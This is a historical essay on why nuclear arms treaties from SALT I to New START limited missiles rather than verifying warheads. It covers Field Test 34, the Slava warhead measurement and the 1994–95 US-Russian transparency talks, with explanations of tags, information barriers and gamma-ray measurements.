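# Why nuclear arms treaties never adopted warhead verification

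## What nuclear treaties counted, and what verifying a warhead involves

Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, has dealt mostly with delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that carry warheads. A warhead is the nuclear explosive device itself. Warhead verification means checking another state's claims about how many warheads it owns, whether an object it presents as a warhead is one, and whether it has taken apart the ones it says it has retired. American agencies first field-tested such methods in the 1960s, and weapons laboratories in the United States, Russia and Britain have worked on the problem since.

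START I (1991), the Moscow Treaty (2002) and New START (2010) all set numerical limits on warheads. But no treaty binding on a nuclear-armed state has required it to let another party confirm by measurement that an object is a genuine warhead, to submit its whole stockpile to a count, or to dismantle warheads under inspection. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has a clause on eliminating them, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

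### What the treaties limited

The 1972 Interim Agreement, the part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) that covered offensive missiles, froze launchers, so a silo counted once whether its missile carried one warhead or several. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles on the American side and 1,618 on the Soviet, with ceilings of 710 and 950 launch tubes on submarines. Neither side sent inspectors. Under Article V of the agreement, which the National Academies reprint, each side relied on its national technical means, its own satellites and other remote sensors.

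The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* required crews to burn or blow up the missile stages, cut the launchers apart and crush the front sections while inspectors watched. It also allowed the owner to remove the "nuclear warhead device" before the missile reached the site, and both countries kept their warheads.

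START I used "warhead" as a unit of account. The treaty, whose text is printed in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, set limits of 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them. Negotiators assigned each existing type of missile a fixed number of warheads. A new type generally counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles (the shells that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere) with which its owner had flight-tested it. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight, up to a set number of aircraft. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one, however many bombs it could hold. Steve Fetter, in a chapter of the volume edited by Zarimpas (2003), *Transparency in Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, quotes the State Department's explanation that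 the term "warhead" in the treaty "is never used to describe a physical object".

The Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the treaty lacked the detailed definitions and counting rules of earlier treaties, and *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, finds that it had no verification provisions. New START brought back data exchanges, notifications and inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2010), and its inspectors counted the reentry vehicles actually on a chosen missile.

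| Agreement | What it limited | What inspectors saw | Was a warhead examined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes | Nothing; there were no inspectors | No |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Destruction of missiles and launchers | No; the owner could remove the device first |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 attributed warheads | Front sections of missiles, among other items | No authentication; some objects could face a test for radiation |
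| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 strategic warheads | Nothing under this treaty | No |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed delivery vehicles, launchers and 1,550 deployed warheads | Reentry vehicles on inspected missiles | Counted, without authentication |

The START I row needs a qualification, because radiation detectors did enter treaty practice. Fuller's *Verification on the Road to Zero* traces their first use to neutron measurements on Soviet SS-25 missiles in support of the INF Treaty, and Fetter notes that START I provided for detectors to confirm that certain objects were or were not nuclear warheads. But the detectors tested only for the presence of radiation. A background-level reading is good evidence that an object is not a warhead, unless the object is shielded. A positive reading is poor evidence that it is one, because any suitable radioactive source would produce the same result.

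Treaties concentrated on delivery vehicles partly because satellites could find them. Under START I, a new silo counted once builders had excavated it and poured the concrete, and a submarine's launch tubes counted once the boat was in the water. Both events are hard to hide from satellites. Bukharin and Luongo (1999) observe in *U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency* that warheads are too small to monitor from space. Warheads are also kept indoors much of the time. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who also wrote for the Zarimpas volume, suggests that even a small country could keep a few dozen in mines, conventional armouries or the basements of guarded government buildings.

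Fetter gives a further reason for limiting missiles first. Delivery vehicles cost far more than warheads, and a state's ability to deliver warheads over long distances matters more than the size of its stockpile. If he is right, negotiators might well have started with missiles even if warheads had been easy to see. Limiting missiles rather than warheads left a gap in the treaties' coverage. Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, writes in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that once a warhead comes off its missile, it goes into storage and is no longer counted. She adds that neither government has so far been willing to let foreign inspectors look around its sensitive warhead facilities.

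### Counting, authentication and dismantlement

Discussions of "verifying warheads" often run together three tasks that can succeed or fail separately.

Warhead counting checks a declared number, on missiles or in storage. For stored warheads the usual proposal relies on tags, unique marks that are hard to forge. Garwin compares them to licence plates. Without plates, a government that wanted to enforce a limit on cars would have to gather them all in one place and count them; with plates, it need only look for cars that lack one. Tags also permit sampling. If a fraction F of the warheads at a large site have invalid tags and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad tag is

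P = 1 − (1 − F)^n.

Fetter calculates that if one tag in ten is invalid, a sample of 20 would include at least one invalid tag 88 per cent of the time, and a sample of 30 would do so 96 per cent of the time. Inspectors would therefore not need to handle every weapon. But they would be testing only the accuracy of the declaration for that site, and could not detect a warhead that the state never declared and keeps somewhere else.

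Warhead authentication means determining whether the tagged object is a warhead. It can rely on measurement or on provenance. An object that inspectors saw being removed from an operational missile, for example, is probably not a dummy. Fuller partly accepts the provenance approach. He proposes that, for a period of deep reductions, a warhead be defined as a compact object with a significant amount of fissile material that its owner declares to be a warhead. He assumes that a state has no important incentive to claim more warheads than it has. This assumption addresses inflated counts but seems weaker against substitution. A state obliged to destroy 500 warheads could hand over 500 dummies containing some plutonium and keep the real ones undeclared, and its declared total would still look honest.

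In monitored dismantlement, inspectors track a warhead until its explosive and nuclear parts are separate. Dismantlement itself is routine. By Garwin's account, nuclear-armed states have taken apart tens of thousands of warheads and recycled many of them into new ones. The hard part is giving foreign inspectors confidence in a process they mostly cannot watch. A full chain of custody, as Bukharin and Luongo describe it, would track the warhead from the time it is removed from its delivery vehicle until the final disposition of its fissile material. A limited chain leaves out the disassembly. Inspectors check the seals on warheads entering the building and on the containers of plutonium and uranium leaving it. Garwin would also halt work periodically so that inspectors could sweep the empty rooms with detectors and confirm that no fissile material had accumulated there. He would rather build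 a small new plant for this than inspect an old one full of ducts and passages.

### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the usual fissile materials, emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. A good detector sorts the rays by energy and produces a spectrum, with a peak for each emission line. This is the obvious way to authenticate a warhead, but a complete spectrum would also reveal part of the warhead's design. Oleg Bukharin's appendix to the Zarimpas volume describes what a trained reader could learn from one. The relative heights of the peaks give the mix of plutonium isotopes, which Russian law classifies. Combined with the detector's efficiency and its distance from the object, they also put a lower limit on the mass. A reader who knows how the isotopes decay can work out how long ago the plant prepared the material. The smooth background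 between the peaks comes partly from rays that scattered on their way out, so it indicates how much other material surrounds the plutonium and roughly how thick it is. Traces of activation products can point to other elements in the device.

Attribute measurement is one of two less demanding methods. It tests whether an object meets agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium and a maximum share of the isotope plutonium-240. It needs no reference warhead and no stored secrets. Garwin thinks it proves little. In his hypothetical example, some warheads contain 4 kilograms of plutonium and others contain 6. The threshold would have to be well below 4 kilograms, or genuine warheads would fail. An owner could then rebuild a 6-kilogram device with only 4 kilograms, keep the other 2 kilograms, and still pass.

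A template measurement compares the object's radiation signature with that of a reference warhead of the same type. It is much harder to fool, but if the host supplies a fake reference at the start, every later fake of the same make will match it. Somebody must also store the reference signature, or template, between inspections, and it contains secret data. Warheads of one type are built to such close tolerances that a match cannot identify an individual weapon, so inspectors need tags and seals for that.

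Either method requires an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes in the classified measurement and shows only a yes or no, typically as a green or red light. Designers use memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, shielding against stray electronic signals, and a circuit that shuts the machine down if someone opens a hatch.

The information barrier protects the secret, but the inspector sees only a light and must trust that it is accurate. Each side therefore needs its own check on the device. In equipment certification, the host checks that the device cannot leak its secrets, for example through a hidden transmitter. In equipment authentication, the inspector checks that the device works as described and has no hidden switch that turns the light green on command. (The literature also uses "authentication" for warhead authentication,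 which is a separate task.) The two checks conflict because the host will want private possession of the device before it goes near a warhead, and may refuse to let it leave the country afterwards, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it. Fuller calls authentication the major unresolved issue with information barriers.

### The baseline problem

Even if all of this worked, the parties would still have to establish a baseline, the number of warheads each state had when the agreement began. In May 1992 Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, told a House subcommittee that Russia had 30,000 warheads, "plus or minus 5,000". Bukharin and Luongo, who cite the testimony, call the margin staggering. They also quote General Eugene Habiger's 1998 figure of 17,000 to 22,000 for Russia's tactical weapons alone, depending on whom one asked in the intelligence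 community.

If Gershwin's estimate is correct and inspectors confirm that Russia has destroyed 2,000 warheads, the estimated stockpile falls from between 25,000 and 35,000 warheads to between 23,000 and 33,000. The range still spans 10,000 warheads, because the inspectors have learned only that the original stockpile held at least 2,000, which nobody disputed.

Hidden warheads matter more as arsenals shrink. Five thousand of them would add a sixth to an arsenal of 30,000, but would outnumber a declared arsenal of 1,000 by five to one. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that verification must become more demanding as numbers approach zero. Cliff and colleagues point out that actual treaties have not followed this pattern, noting that the Moscow Treaty made deeper cuts than START I but had no verification measures.

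Fuller argues that the baseline problem does not make verification futile, because accurately verifying dismantled warheads can reduce the margin of error when combined with other technical measures and better political relations. Subtraction alone does not narrow the estimate until very late, when the number destroyed exceeds the estimate's low end. For example, 28,000 confirmed dismantlements would rule out any starting figure below 28,000. Well before then, however, inspectors could gather other evidence from each genuine warhead. If the state has declared serial numbers and assembly dates, they can compare these with factory records, and they can compare the recovered plutonium with what the reactors produced. Fetter describes a physical check on that production, since isotope ratios in a reactor's permanent structure show how much plutonium it made over its lifetime. The International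 Atomic Energy Agency used operating records in this way to help confirm South Africa's declaration of its enriched uranium, but South Africa had completed only six devices, with a seventh unfinished, and had already given up and dismantled its weapons.

States could also commit to a warhead inventory before they trusted each other enough to share it. In Garwin's scheme, each side draws up a table with one line per warhead, giving its identity and location. It runs each line through a hash function, a published procedure that reduces a text to a short digest from which nobody can recover the original. The sides exchange only the digests. Years later, when an inspector visits a bunker, the host reveals the line for the warhead being inspected, and the inspector recomputes the digest to see whether it matches. A state could not secretly change its table after the exchange, though it could have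 left warheads out from the start.

Five explanations for the missing treaty provisions are worth checking against the record, and more than one may be true. The technology may have been immature, with too few devices past the prototype stage for governments to rely on them in a treaty. Political demand may have been weak, because leaders could get the reductions they wanted by counting missiles and launchers. Classification law may have been an obstacle, since the US Atomic Energy Act requires a formal Agreement for Cooperation before American officials can exchange classified nuclear information with another state. Each side may have distrusted any equipment that the other had built or had access to in private. Or relations between Washington and Moscow may have collapsed before negotiators could turn the technical work into treaty text.

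## 1967–1991: a first field test, and treaties that limited missiles

In the summer of 1967, five years before SALT I, American military officers spent thirteen weeks trying to tell real nuclear weapons from fakes. The exercise, Field Test 34, was part of Project Cloud Gap. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency started the project in 1963 to find out whether arms control measures were technically feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*.

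By September 1965, the United States had offered to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium into peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000, and Soviet diplomats had objected that this was not disarmament. That month Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, responded by proposing that both countries obtain the material by destroying nuclear weapons in front of observers. The U.S. government then needed to know whether Soviet observers would believe what they saw, and how much they would learn about American weapon designs.

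### What inspectors could tell in 1967

The final report, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes a test with 40 weapons due for retirement and 32 fakes. Workers took the weapons apart at the Pantex plant in Texas. Rocky Flats in Colorado recovered the plutonium, Oak Ridge in Tennessee recovered the uranium, and Paducah in Kentucky disposed of the other parts. The 26 inspectors, all but one of them serving officers, had some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry and ten days of training. They examined the objects that went in and the materials that came out, but never saw the disassembly. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons plants, recorded every classified fact exposed to the inspectors.

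The organisers varied how closely the teams could look. Each level in the table includes everything allowed at the level above it.

| Access to the weapons | Correct calls, all objects | Correct calls, real weapons | Correct calls, fakes | Classified items exposed at all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the outside, with markings and doors taped over | 48% | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| Look through open access doors; use Geiger counters | 68% | 90% | 40% | 41 |
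| Take photographs; use neutron counters and gamma-ray spectrometers | 75% | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| Study X-ray plates | 80% | 95% | 62% | 112 |

Each batch held ten real weapons and eight fakes, so a team that called every object real would have been right 56 per cent of the time. The inspectors did worse than that when they could see only the outside of the objects. They missed nearly all the fakes and also rejected some real weapons, which the agency attributed to guessing.

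The scores at the higher levels depend a good deal on which fakes the organisers chose. All contained some plutonium or uranium. The organisers expected inspectors to catch one type with a Geiger counter, another with a gamma-ray spectrometer and a third on the X-ray plates. They expected the fourth, a modified training warhead from the Hawk anti-aircraft missile, to pass at every level. A government intent on cheating would presumably have built more fakes like the Hawk one, and the inspectors would have scored worse.

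X-rays raised the share of correct calls by only five percentage points but nearly doubled the number of classified items exposed. The totals count some facts more than once, because inspectors could learn them at several sites. Without the repeats, the lowest level exposed 33 items and the highest 60. Much of the leakage had nothing to do with instruments. Inspectors could measure a radar antenna on one weapon's casing and work out the frequency of its fuze. They deduced the dimensions of plutonium cores from empty shipping containers. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material from a work area, and laboratory analysis of it revealed another secret.

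After the field work, five teams from the weapons laboratories repeated the exercise on paper, with an added level of access equivalent to a full view of the disassembly. At that level they made no mistakes. Some were still only 99 per cent sure, because a small, invisible error in a critical dimension could ruin a weapon's yield. A separate panel scored what a foreign government would gain at each level. It gave an outside view an average of 9 points, X-rays 97 and full access 445.

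Inspectors also had to check the recovered uranium and plutonium in laboratories that the host controlled. Plant staff secretly interfered with 187 of 504 sample operations, for example by remotely adjusting a mass spectrometer so that uranium appeared more enriched than it was. The inspectors caught seven of these deceptions, mostly through luck. In one case they overheard a technician say that somebody had changed a part the night before. Three professional scientists from Oak Ridge, brought in as the best available inspectors, faced twelve deceptions and caught none. The agency concluded that inspectors needed complete control of the laboratory. Weighing was no substitute, because the weight of what went into the process and the weight of what came out differed by as much as 800 pounds. That was about 3 per cent of a batch's weight but 93 per cent of the weight of all the fissile material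 recovered from a batch.

The findings left little room for compromise. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought that a purpose-built plant, with masked weapons and blended uranium, could limit the leakage at the lowest level of access to one classified item. But inspectors with that level of access would have very little confidence that the weapons were real. To be reasonably certain, they would need access to the entire process. The test included nothing like an information barrier, so any reading that helped inspectors identify a weapon also showed them whatever else it revealed.

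Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission had doubted from the start that the test was worth running. In *Project Cloud Gap*, a memorandum of November 1967, the commission's adviser on disarmament told the commissioners that the only way to prove positively that a weapon was real would be to fire it, which he did not consider sensible. He also reported that the government had already decided it would be "immaterial whether real weapons are in fact destroyed", provided the agreed uranium and plutonium were transferred.

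This was consistent with the aims of the U.S. proposal, which were to end the production of fissile material for weapons and then transfer existing stocks. Each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium given up reduced the supply for bombs by the same amount, whether it came from a warhead or from storage. The United States had added warhead destruction to the offer to meet a Soviet objection, and no agreement requiring it followed. The findings also stayed out of public debate for two decades. *The 1969 ACDA Study on Warhead Development* (von Hippel, 1990), which summarizes the report, explains that the agency retrieved it from its archives and declassified most of it after a freedom-of-information request.

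### Treaties that left warheads alone

The INF Treaty shows how well limits on missiles alone suited both governments. The banned missiles were alarming because they could hit targets across Europe within minutes, and destroying them ended that threat. Taylor (1989), in *Verified Elimination of Nuclear Warheads*, pointed out that the treaty did not restrict the warheads each country kept, and that negotiators expected START to work in much the same way. The United States later rebuilt warheads from its Pershing II missiles as bombs for aircraft.

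START I went further by letting inspectors look at the front end of a missile. The treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The Soviet SS-18 and the American Peacekeeper each counted as ten, the Minuteman III as three and the SS-25 as one. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, then multiply to get the number of warheads. Because a missile might carry more warheads than its assigned number, the treaty also gave each side up to ten reentry vehicle inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile, and the host exposed its front section. The host could cover the reentry vehicles, provided the inspectors could still count them.

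The inspectors checked that a missile carried no more warheads than the treaty counted it as carrying. A missile that counted as ten warheads and carried six complied, and the treaty's total still included the four missing warheads. No one tested whether the covered objects contained nuclear explosives. This hardly mattered for the purposes of START I, since a state that mounted dummies on its missiles would have used up part of its own allowance.

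### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

Inspectors did need information about the warheads inside a closed missile to verify one treaty, the INF Treaty. It banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, and permitted the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. Their first stages looked alike from outside. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on large trucks, and the Soviet Union stationed SS-25s at former SS-20 bases. An American inspector at one of these bases would see a closed canister and have to decide which missile was in it.

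The solution was to count neutrons. Weapons plutonium always contains some of the isotope plutonium-240, whose nuclei occasionally split without any outside trigger. Each gram of it releases roughly a thousand neutrons a second. Suppose a warhead holds 4 kilograms of plutonium, 6 per cent of it plutonium-240. That is 240 grams, which emit about 240,000 neutrons a second, and three such warheads emit about 720,000. If one ignores scattering and absorption, the number crossing each square centimetre every second at a distance of one metre from a single warhead is

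240,000 ÷ (4π × 100²) ≈ 1.9,

which is far above the natural background. The canister wall stops few of these neutrons. Three warheads clustered around a missile's axis also produce a different pattern along and around the tube from a single warhead sitting on it. Inspectors could therefore take readings outside the canister and check whether they fitted an SS-25.

Both governments could accept this method because a simple neutron counter does not record gamma-ray energies, so it reveals neither the mix of isotopes nor the other details in a full spectrum. The Soviet Union could keep its new missiles sealed and continue using its old bases, while the United States could rule out a banned missile without asking to see a warhead. The inspectors also had a much easier task than those at Pantex in 1967, because they only had to distinguish between two known missiles rather than prove that a warhead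 was genuine.

### A warhead in the Black Sea

Cruise missiles launched from ships were a harder problem. They are small, a ship can carry them out of sight, and a nuclear one can look the same as a conventional one, so counting delivery vehicles did not show how many nuclear weapons were at sea. During the START negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted limits on the nuclear versions. The United States, which led in these weapons, replied that nobody could verify such limits. Cliff and colleagues add that the US Navy objected to any measure that would reveal whether a ship visiting a foreign port carried nuclear warheads.

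To try to disprove the American claim, the Soviet side let five American scientists board the cruiser *Slava* near Yalta on 5 July 1989 and measure a nuclear warhead on a cruise missile. The scientists came with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental organisation, which ran the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The US government had discouraged the trip because it did not want to encourage a Soviet request to visit an American warship. A year earlier, government scientists from the two countries had measured each other's underground nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, but nobody had arranged anything similar for warheads.

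The Americans put a high-resolution gamma-ray detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead and ran it for about 20 minutes. The missile stayed inside its launch tube, and the gamma rays had to pass through the casing. Peaks in the spectrum showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Other lines came from the decay of uranium-232, which suggested that the uranium had once been reactor fuel. The team could also estimate the uranium's enrichment. It used no information barrier and kept the whole spectrum.

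According to Cliff and colleagues, most analysts think that this single reading revealed neither the warhead's yield nor sensitive details of its design. Thomas Cochran, who led the American team, told them that the team took only one reading to avoid revealing such information. A series at different distances might have let the scientists locate the warhead's stages and estimate the gap between them. But the reading did contain information of a kind that governments protect, including the mix of plutonium isotopes. Cliff and colleagues doubt that any government would permit the same experiment today.

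Soviet scientists tried to detect the warhead from farther away. A quarter of a square metre of gamma-ray detectors on a passing ship failed to find it. Helicopters carrying a neutron detector then flew past at distances of 30 and 80 metres, and the operators counted a detection only when the signal rose three standard deviations above the background. If the background averaged 100 counts, for example, the standard deviation would be about 10, the square root of the average, and a detection would require about 130 counts. The scientists reported at least 95 per cent confidence that the target ship carried a neutron source, and they identified the part of the ship that held it.

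Even so, this was close to the best case for remote detection. The launcher stood unshielded above the deck, and everyone knew there was one warhead to find. The signal weakens quickly with distance. At 80 metres it is about a seventh as strong as at 30, without counting absorption by the air. The helicopter crew also could not confirm that the object was a warhead or tell what type it was, which would have required going aboard.

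The experiment did not lead to treaty limits. Later in 1989, Cochran complained that the United States had agreed at the December 1987 summit to joint experiments on verifying cruise missiles at sea, had since done nothing about them, and was prejudging the outcome of further research. He was not a neutral witness, but the US government had tried to stop his team from travelling, which is consistent with his complaint. The two governments left these missiles out of START. In a joint statement of 1990, they accepted a ceiling of 880 deployed nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres and agreed to declare their planned deployments each year. They also promised to look for effective ways to verify limits, but did not repeat the experiment.

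### Whether better technology would have mattered

Field Test 34 is the best evidence that immature technology held warhead verification back. In 1967 nobody could show a foreign inspector that a warhead was real without also showing how it worked. If diplomats had wanted monitored dismantlement in SALT I, they would have had no acceptable procedure to write into the text. The experiments of 1989 did not solve this problem, because the measurement that identified the *Slava*'s warhead also exposed classified information, and the helicopter's reading was too crude to identify anything.

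Still, the governments had not asked for such a procedure. American officials had decided before the 1967 test was over that what happened to the warheads did not matter to their proposal. The INF Treaty and START I allowed both sides to keep their warheads. When the SS-25 created a problem that a radiation measurement could solve, the two governments adopted one. This suggests that a missing device was not the main obstacle, but it does not prove that they could have authenticated warheads, because the equipment was simple and the question was narrow. For cruise missiles at sea, it is harder to tell whether the obstacle was a lack of technical means or unwillingness. American officials said that verification was impossible, but they also had an advantage to protect and a navy that did not want inspectors.

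Weak demand probably helped keep the technology immature. Non-government scientists did much of the joint work. In 1987, for example, the Federation of American Scientists began a five-year project with scientists from the Soviet Academy of Sciences on how to verify deep nuclear reductions, including the destruction of warheads.

American weapons laboratories took up the subject again as the Cold War ended, largely in secret. An Energy Department list, *Detailed Summary of Previous Dismantlement Studies*, includes a three-volume study from November 1990 of options for a dedicated dismantlement centre, the kind of single plant that the organisers of Field Test 34 had recommended, and a 90-page report to Congress from July 1991 on verifying warhead dismantlement and controlling nuclear materials. The department classified both as Secret Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category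 for information about nuclear weapon design. Soon afterwards JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, studied the subject for the Defense Department, including how much national technical means could monitor, both alone and combined with other methods.

By then the political reasons for leaving warheads out of treaties had begun to weaken. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it became urgent to know where its warheads were and who controlled them. When the Senate approved START I in 1992, it asked the president to seek monitoring of warhead stockpiles in the next treaty. A year later the Office of Technology Assessment (1993), which advised Congress on technical questions, still found no international agreement on dismantling warheads.

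## 1992–1995: official talks on warheads and the barrier of classified information

The Senate's 1992 request for monitoring of warhead stockpiles began as an amendment by Senator Joseph Biden. START I did not count stored warheads, and senators worried that Russia could quickly put them back on its missiles, or lose control of some of them as the Soviet state broke up. The amendment became a condition of the Senate's approval, which is reprinted in Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*. In connection with "any further agreement reducing strategic offensive arms", the president was to seek an arrangement for monitoring the number of stockpiled nuclear weapons on each party's territory, and the location and inventory of plants that could produce or process significant quantities of fissile material. The condition listed reciprocal inspections and data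 exchanges as possible methods, but did not mention authenticating warheads or monitoring their dismantlement.

The Senate's condition could do little to secure an agreement. It required the president only to "seek" an arrangement, so an administration could have complied by raising the subject, even if talks failed. The Senate also had no power over Russia, which would have had to agree. Negotiations on START II were nearly finished in the autumn of 1992, so officials took the condition to apply to a later START III. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993. It cut each side to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads and added four inspections of reentry vehicles a year to START I's ten, but did not cover warheads in storage. However, Hafemeister credits the condition with prompting much of the US government's later work on how to monitor warheads.

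START II, which never entered into force, shows why stored warheads worried the Senate. The treaty would have let Russia keep 105 SS-19 missiles, each built for six warheads, provided that each carried only one. Russia could have quickly put the other five back on every missile, adding 525 warheads. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee pointed this out in December 1995 in *Senate Executive Report 104-10*. The committee encouraged further talks on dismantlement but did not make them a condition of approval.

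The same committee wanted the United States to keep a large reserve of its own. It expected the country to have about 8,500 warheads under a treaty that allowed it to deploy 3,500, and expected the Energy Department to regulate dismantlement to keep the stockpile large enough. Under a treaty that counted every warhead, Russia could have demanded cuts to this hedge stockpile, the warheads kept ready to go back on missiles and bombers.

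Meanwhile, both countries were promising to destroy thousands of non-strategic warheads, those for shorter-range and battlefield weapons. The pledges included no monitoring, so neither country could confirm that the other had kept its word. Bush announced the American withdrawals in 1991, and Gorbachev and then Yeltsin made similar pledges. According to Hafemeister, fully carrying out the pledges would have meant destroying about 5,000 American warheads and, by the CIA's estimate, between 5,000 and 15,000 Russian ones.

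### The talks that began in 1994

At their summit in January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the goal of making nuclear reductions transparent and irreversible. A joint working group took up the subject in May, with five topics on its agenda. Officials called the effort the Safeguards, Transparency and Irreversibility initiative. According to Bukharin and Luongo, its main purpose was to ensure that neither country reused the fissile material from eliminated warheads in new ones.

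| Subject | Purpose | Position when the talks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for Cooperation | Allow the governments to exchange classified nuclear information | Broad agreement on how to protect the information, but no concluded agreement |
| Stockpile data exchange | Replace estimates of warheads and fissile material with declared figures | A detailed list of the data to exchange, then stalemate |
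| Spot checks | Increase confidence in the declarations of fissile material | No exchange of declarations to check |
| Mutual Reciprocal Inspections | Confirm that sealed containers held plutonium or uranium components from warheads | Successful demonstrations, but no agreement on which measurements to use |
| Limited chain of custody | Follow surplus warheads and recovered material with tags and seals | No discussion of specifics |

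American officials hoped for much more than a count. Hafemeister describes a plan that included visits to the plants that had produced fissile material, exchanges of their production records, and measures to confirm that surplus warheads existed and were awaiting dismantlement. But the plan for checking stocks of fissile material excluded naval fuel and material still inside weapons. Even if the talks had succeeded, inspectors could not have measured the material in the active arsenal.

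In May 1995, Clinton and Yeltsin restated their aims in the *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility of the Process of Reducing Nuclear Weapons* (Public Papers of the Presidents). They promised to negotiate regular exchanges of data on total warhead stockpiles, and reciprocal monitoring of stored fissile material from dismantled warheads. They promised only to "examine and seek to define" further measures on eliminating the warheads.

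The statement also tied progress on monitoring to progress on a storage facility for fissile material that the United States was helping Russia build at Mayak in the Urals. It ruled out any exchange of information until the relevant arrangements had entered into force, so much of the programme depended on completing the Agreement for Cooperation.

### A narrow view of the plutonium

Technical work moved faster than the diplomacy. Between 14 and 23 November 1994, American and Russian specialists met at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, to test a way to inspect plutonium in a closed container. They used a high-purity germanium detector, the same kind the American scientists had taken aboard the *Slava*. This time they used only gamma rays with energies between 630 and 670 kiloelectronvolts (keV).

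That part of the spectrum contains a line from plutonium-240 at about 642 keV and one from plutonium-239 at about 646 keV. The detector on the *Slava* could distinguish energies about 2 keV apart, enough to separate the two lines. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, usually about 6 per cent, while plutonium from the spent fuel of a power reactor often contains more than 20 per cent. The relative size of the two peaks therefore shows which kind of plutonium is in the container.

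A gram of plutonium-240 emits about three times as many gamma rays in its line as a gram of plutonium-239 emits in the line beside it. If A₆₄₂ and A₆₄₆ are the numbers of counts in the two peaks, the ratio of the masses is

M₂₄₀ / M₂₃₉ ≈ (A₆₄₂ / A₆₄₆) ÷ 3.

Suppose the detector records 200 counts in the first peak and 1,000 in the second. The ratio of the masses is about 0.067, so plutonium-240 makes up roughly 6 per cent of the total. Inspectors do not need to know how thick the container is or how far away the plutonium sits. The two lines are so close in energy that the container absorbs almost the same share of each, and the detector detects them almost equally well.

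The strength of the signal also gives a minimum mass. Each gram of plutonium-239 emits about 340 gamma rays a second at 646 keV. If a detector would record a fraction f of them with nothing in the way, and it records C counts a second, the container must hold at least

m = C / (340 × f)

grams. With f equal to 0.00002 and two counts a second, the minimum is about 290 grams. Any material that absorbs gamma rays on the way to the detector means that the true figure is higher.

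The mass of plutonium could be much higher than the gamma-ray reading suggests, because plutonium absorbs its own gamma rays. Most of those that escape start in the outer few millimetres. For a thick, solid ball of radius R, the share that escapes without a collision is roughly 3/(4μR), where μ measures how strongly the metal absorbs gamma rays. A 4-kilogram ball has a radius of about 3.9 centimetres at a density of 15.7 grams per cubic centimetre, and μ at the measured energy is about 2.4 per centimetre, so only 8 per cent escape. The ball would therefore produce about the same reading as 300 grams of plutonium spread thinly. A state that wanted to cheat could put a few hundred grams in the container and keep the rest.

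In 1995, the specialists discussed combining the gamma-ray test with two others. Neutrons pass through plutonium much more easily than gamma rays do, so counting them would give an approximate mass. Scanning the container with a gamma-ray detector would show the size and shape of the object inside. Together, these tests would make it much harder to substitute a smaller piece of metal, but they would also reveal more about the warhead's core.

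Looking at only 40 keV of the spectrum hid the main uranium lines and most of the smooth background. But the result still included the isotopic ratio, which Russia classified. The host also had to trust that nobody would record the rest of the spectrum, since a germanium detector picks up gamma rays across the whole range. Later designers put such detectors behind information barriers.

The technique also could not show that a warhead had been dismantled. Both countries had large stocks of weapons-grade plutonium, and a container that passed could have been filled from those stocks. To link a container to a particular warhead, inspectors would have needed a chain of custody, which the working group never discussed in detail.

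### Why the exchange needed a special agreement

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data includes information about the production of fissile material as well as weapon design. The act makes an exception that allows sharing for mutual defence. Hafemeister explains that Russia had no defence agreement with the United States, so the Energy Department first had to negotiate an Agreement for Cooperation.

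Congress had already authorised an agreement under which the two countries could share limited amounts of national security information that both considered useful for monitoring. According to Hafemeister, it did so through the defence authorisation acts for fiscal years 1993 and 1994, which amended the Atomic Energy Act. The amended act no longer ruled out the exchange, but the administration still had to negotiate the terms and complete the legal process.

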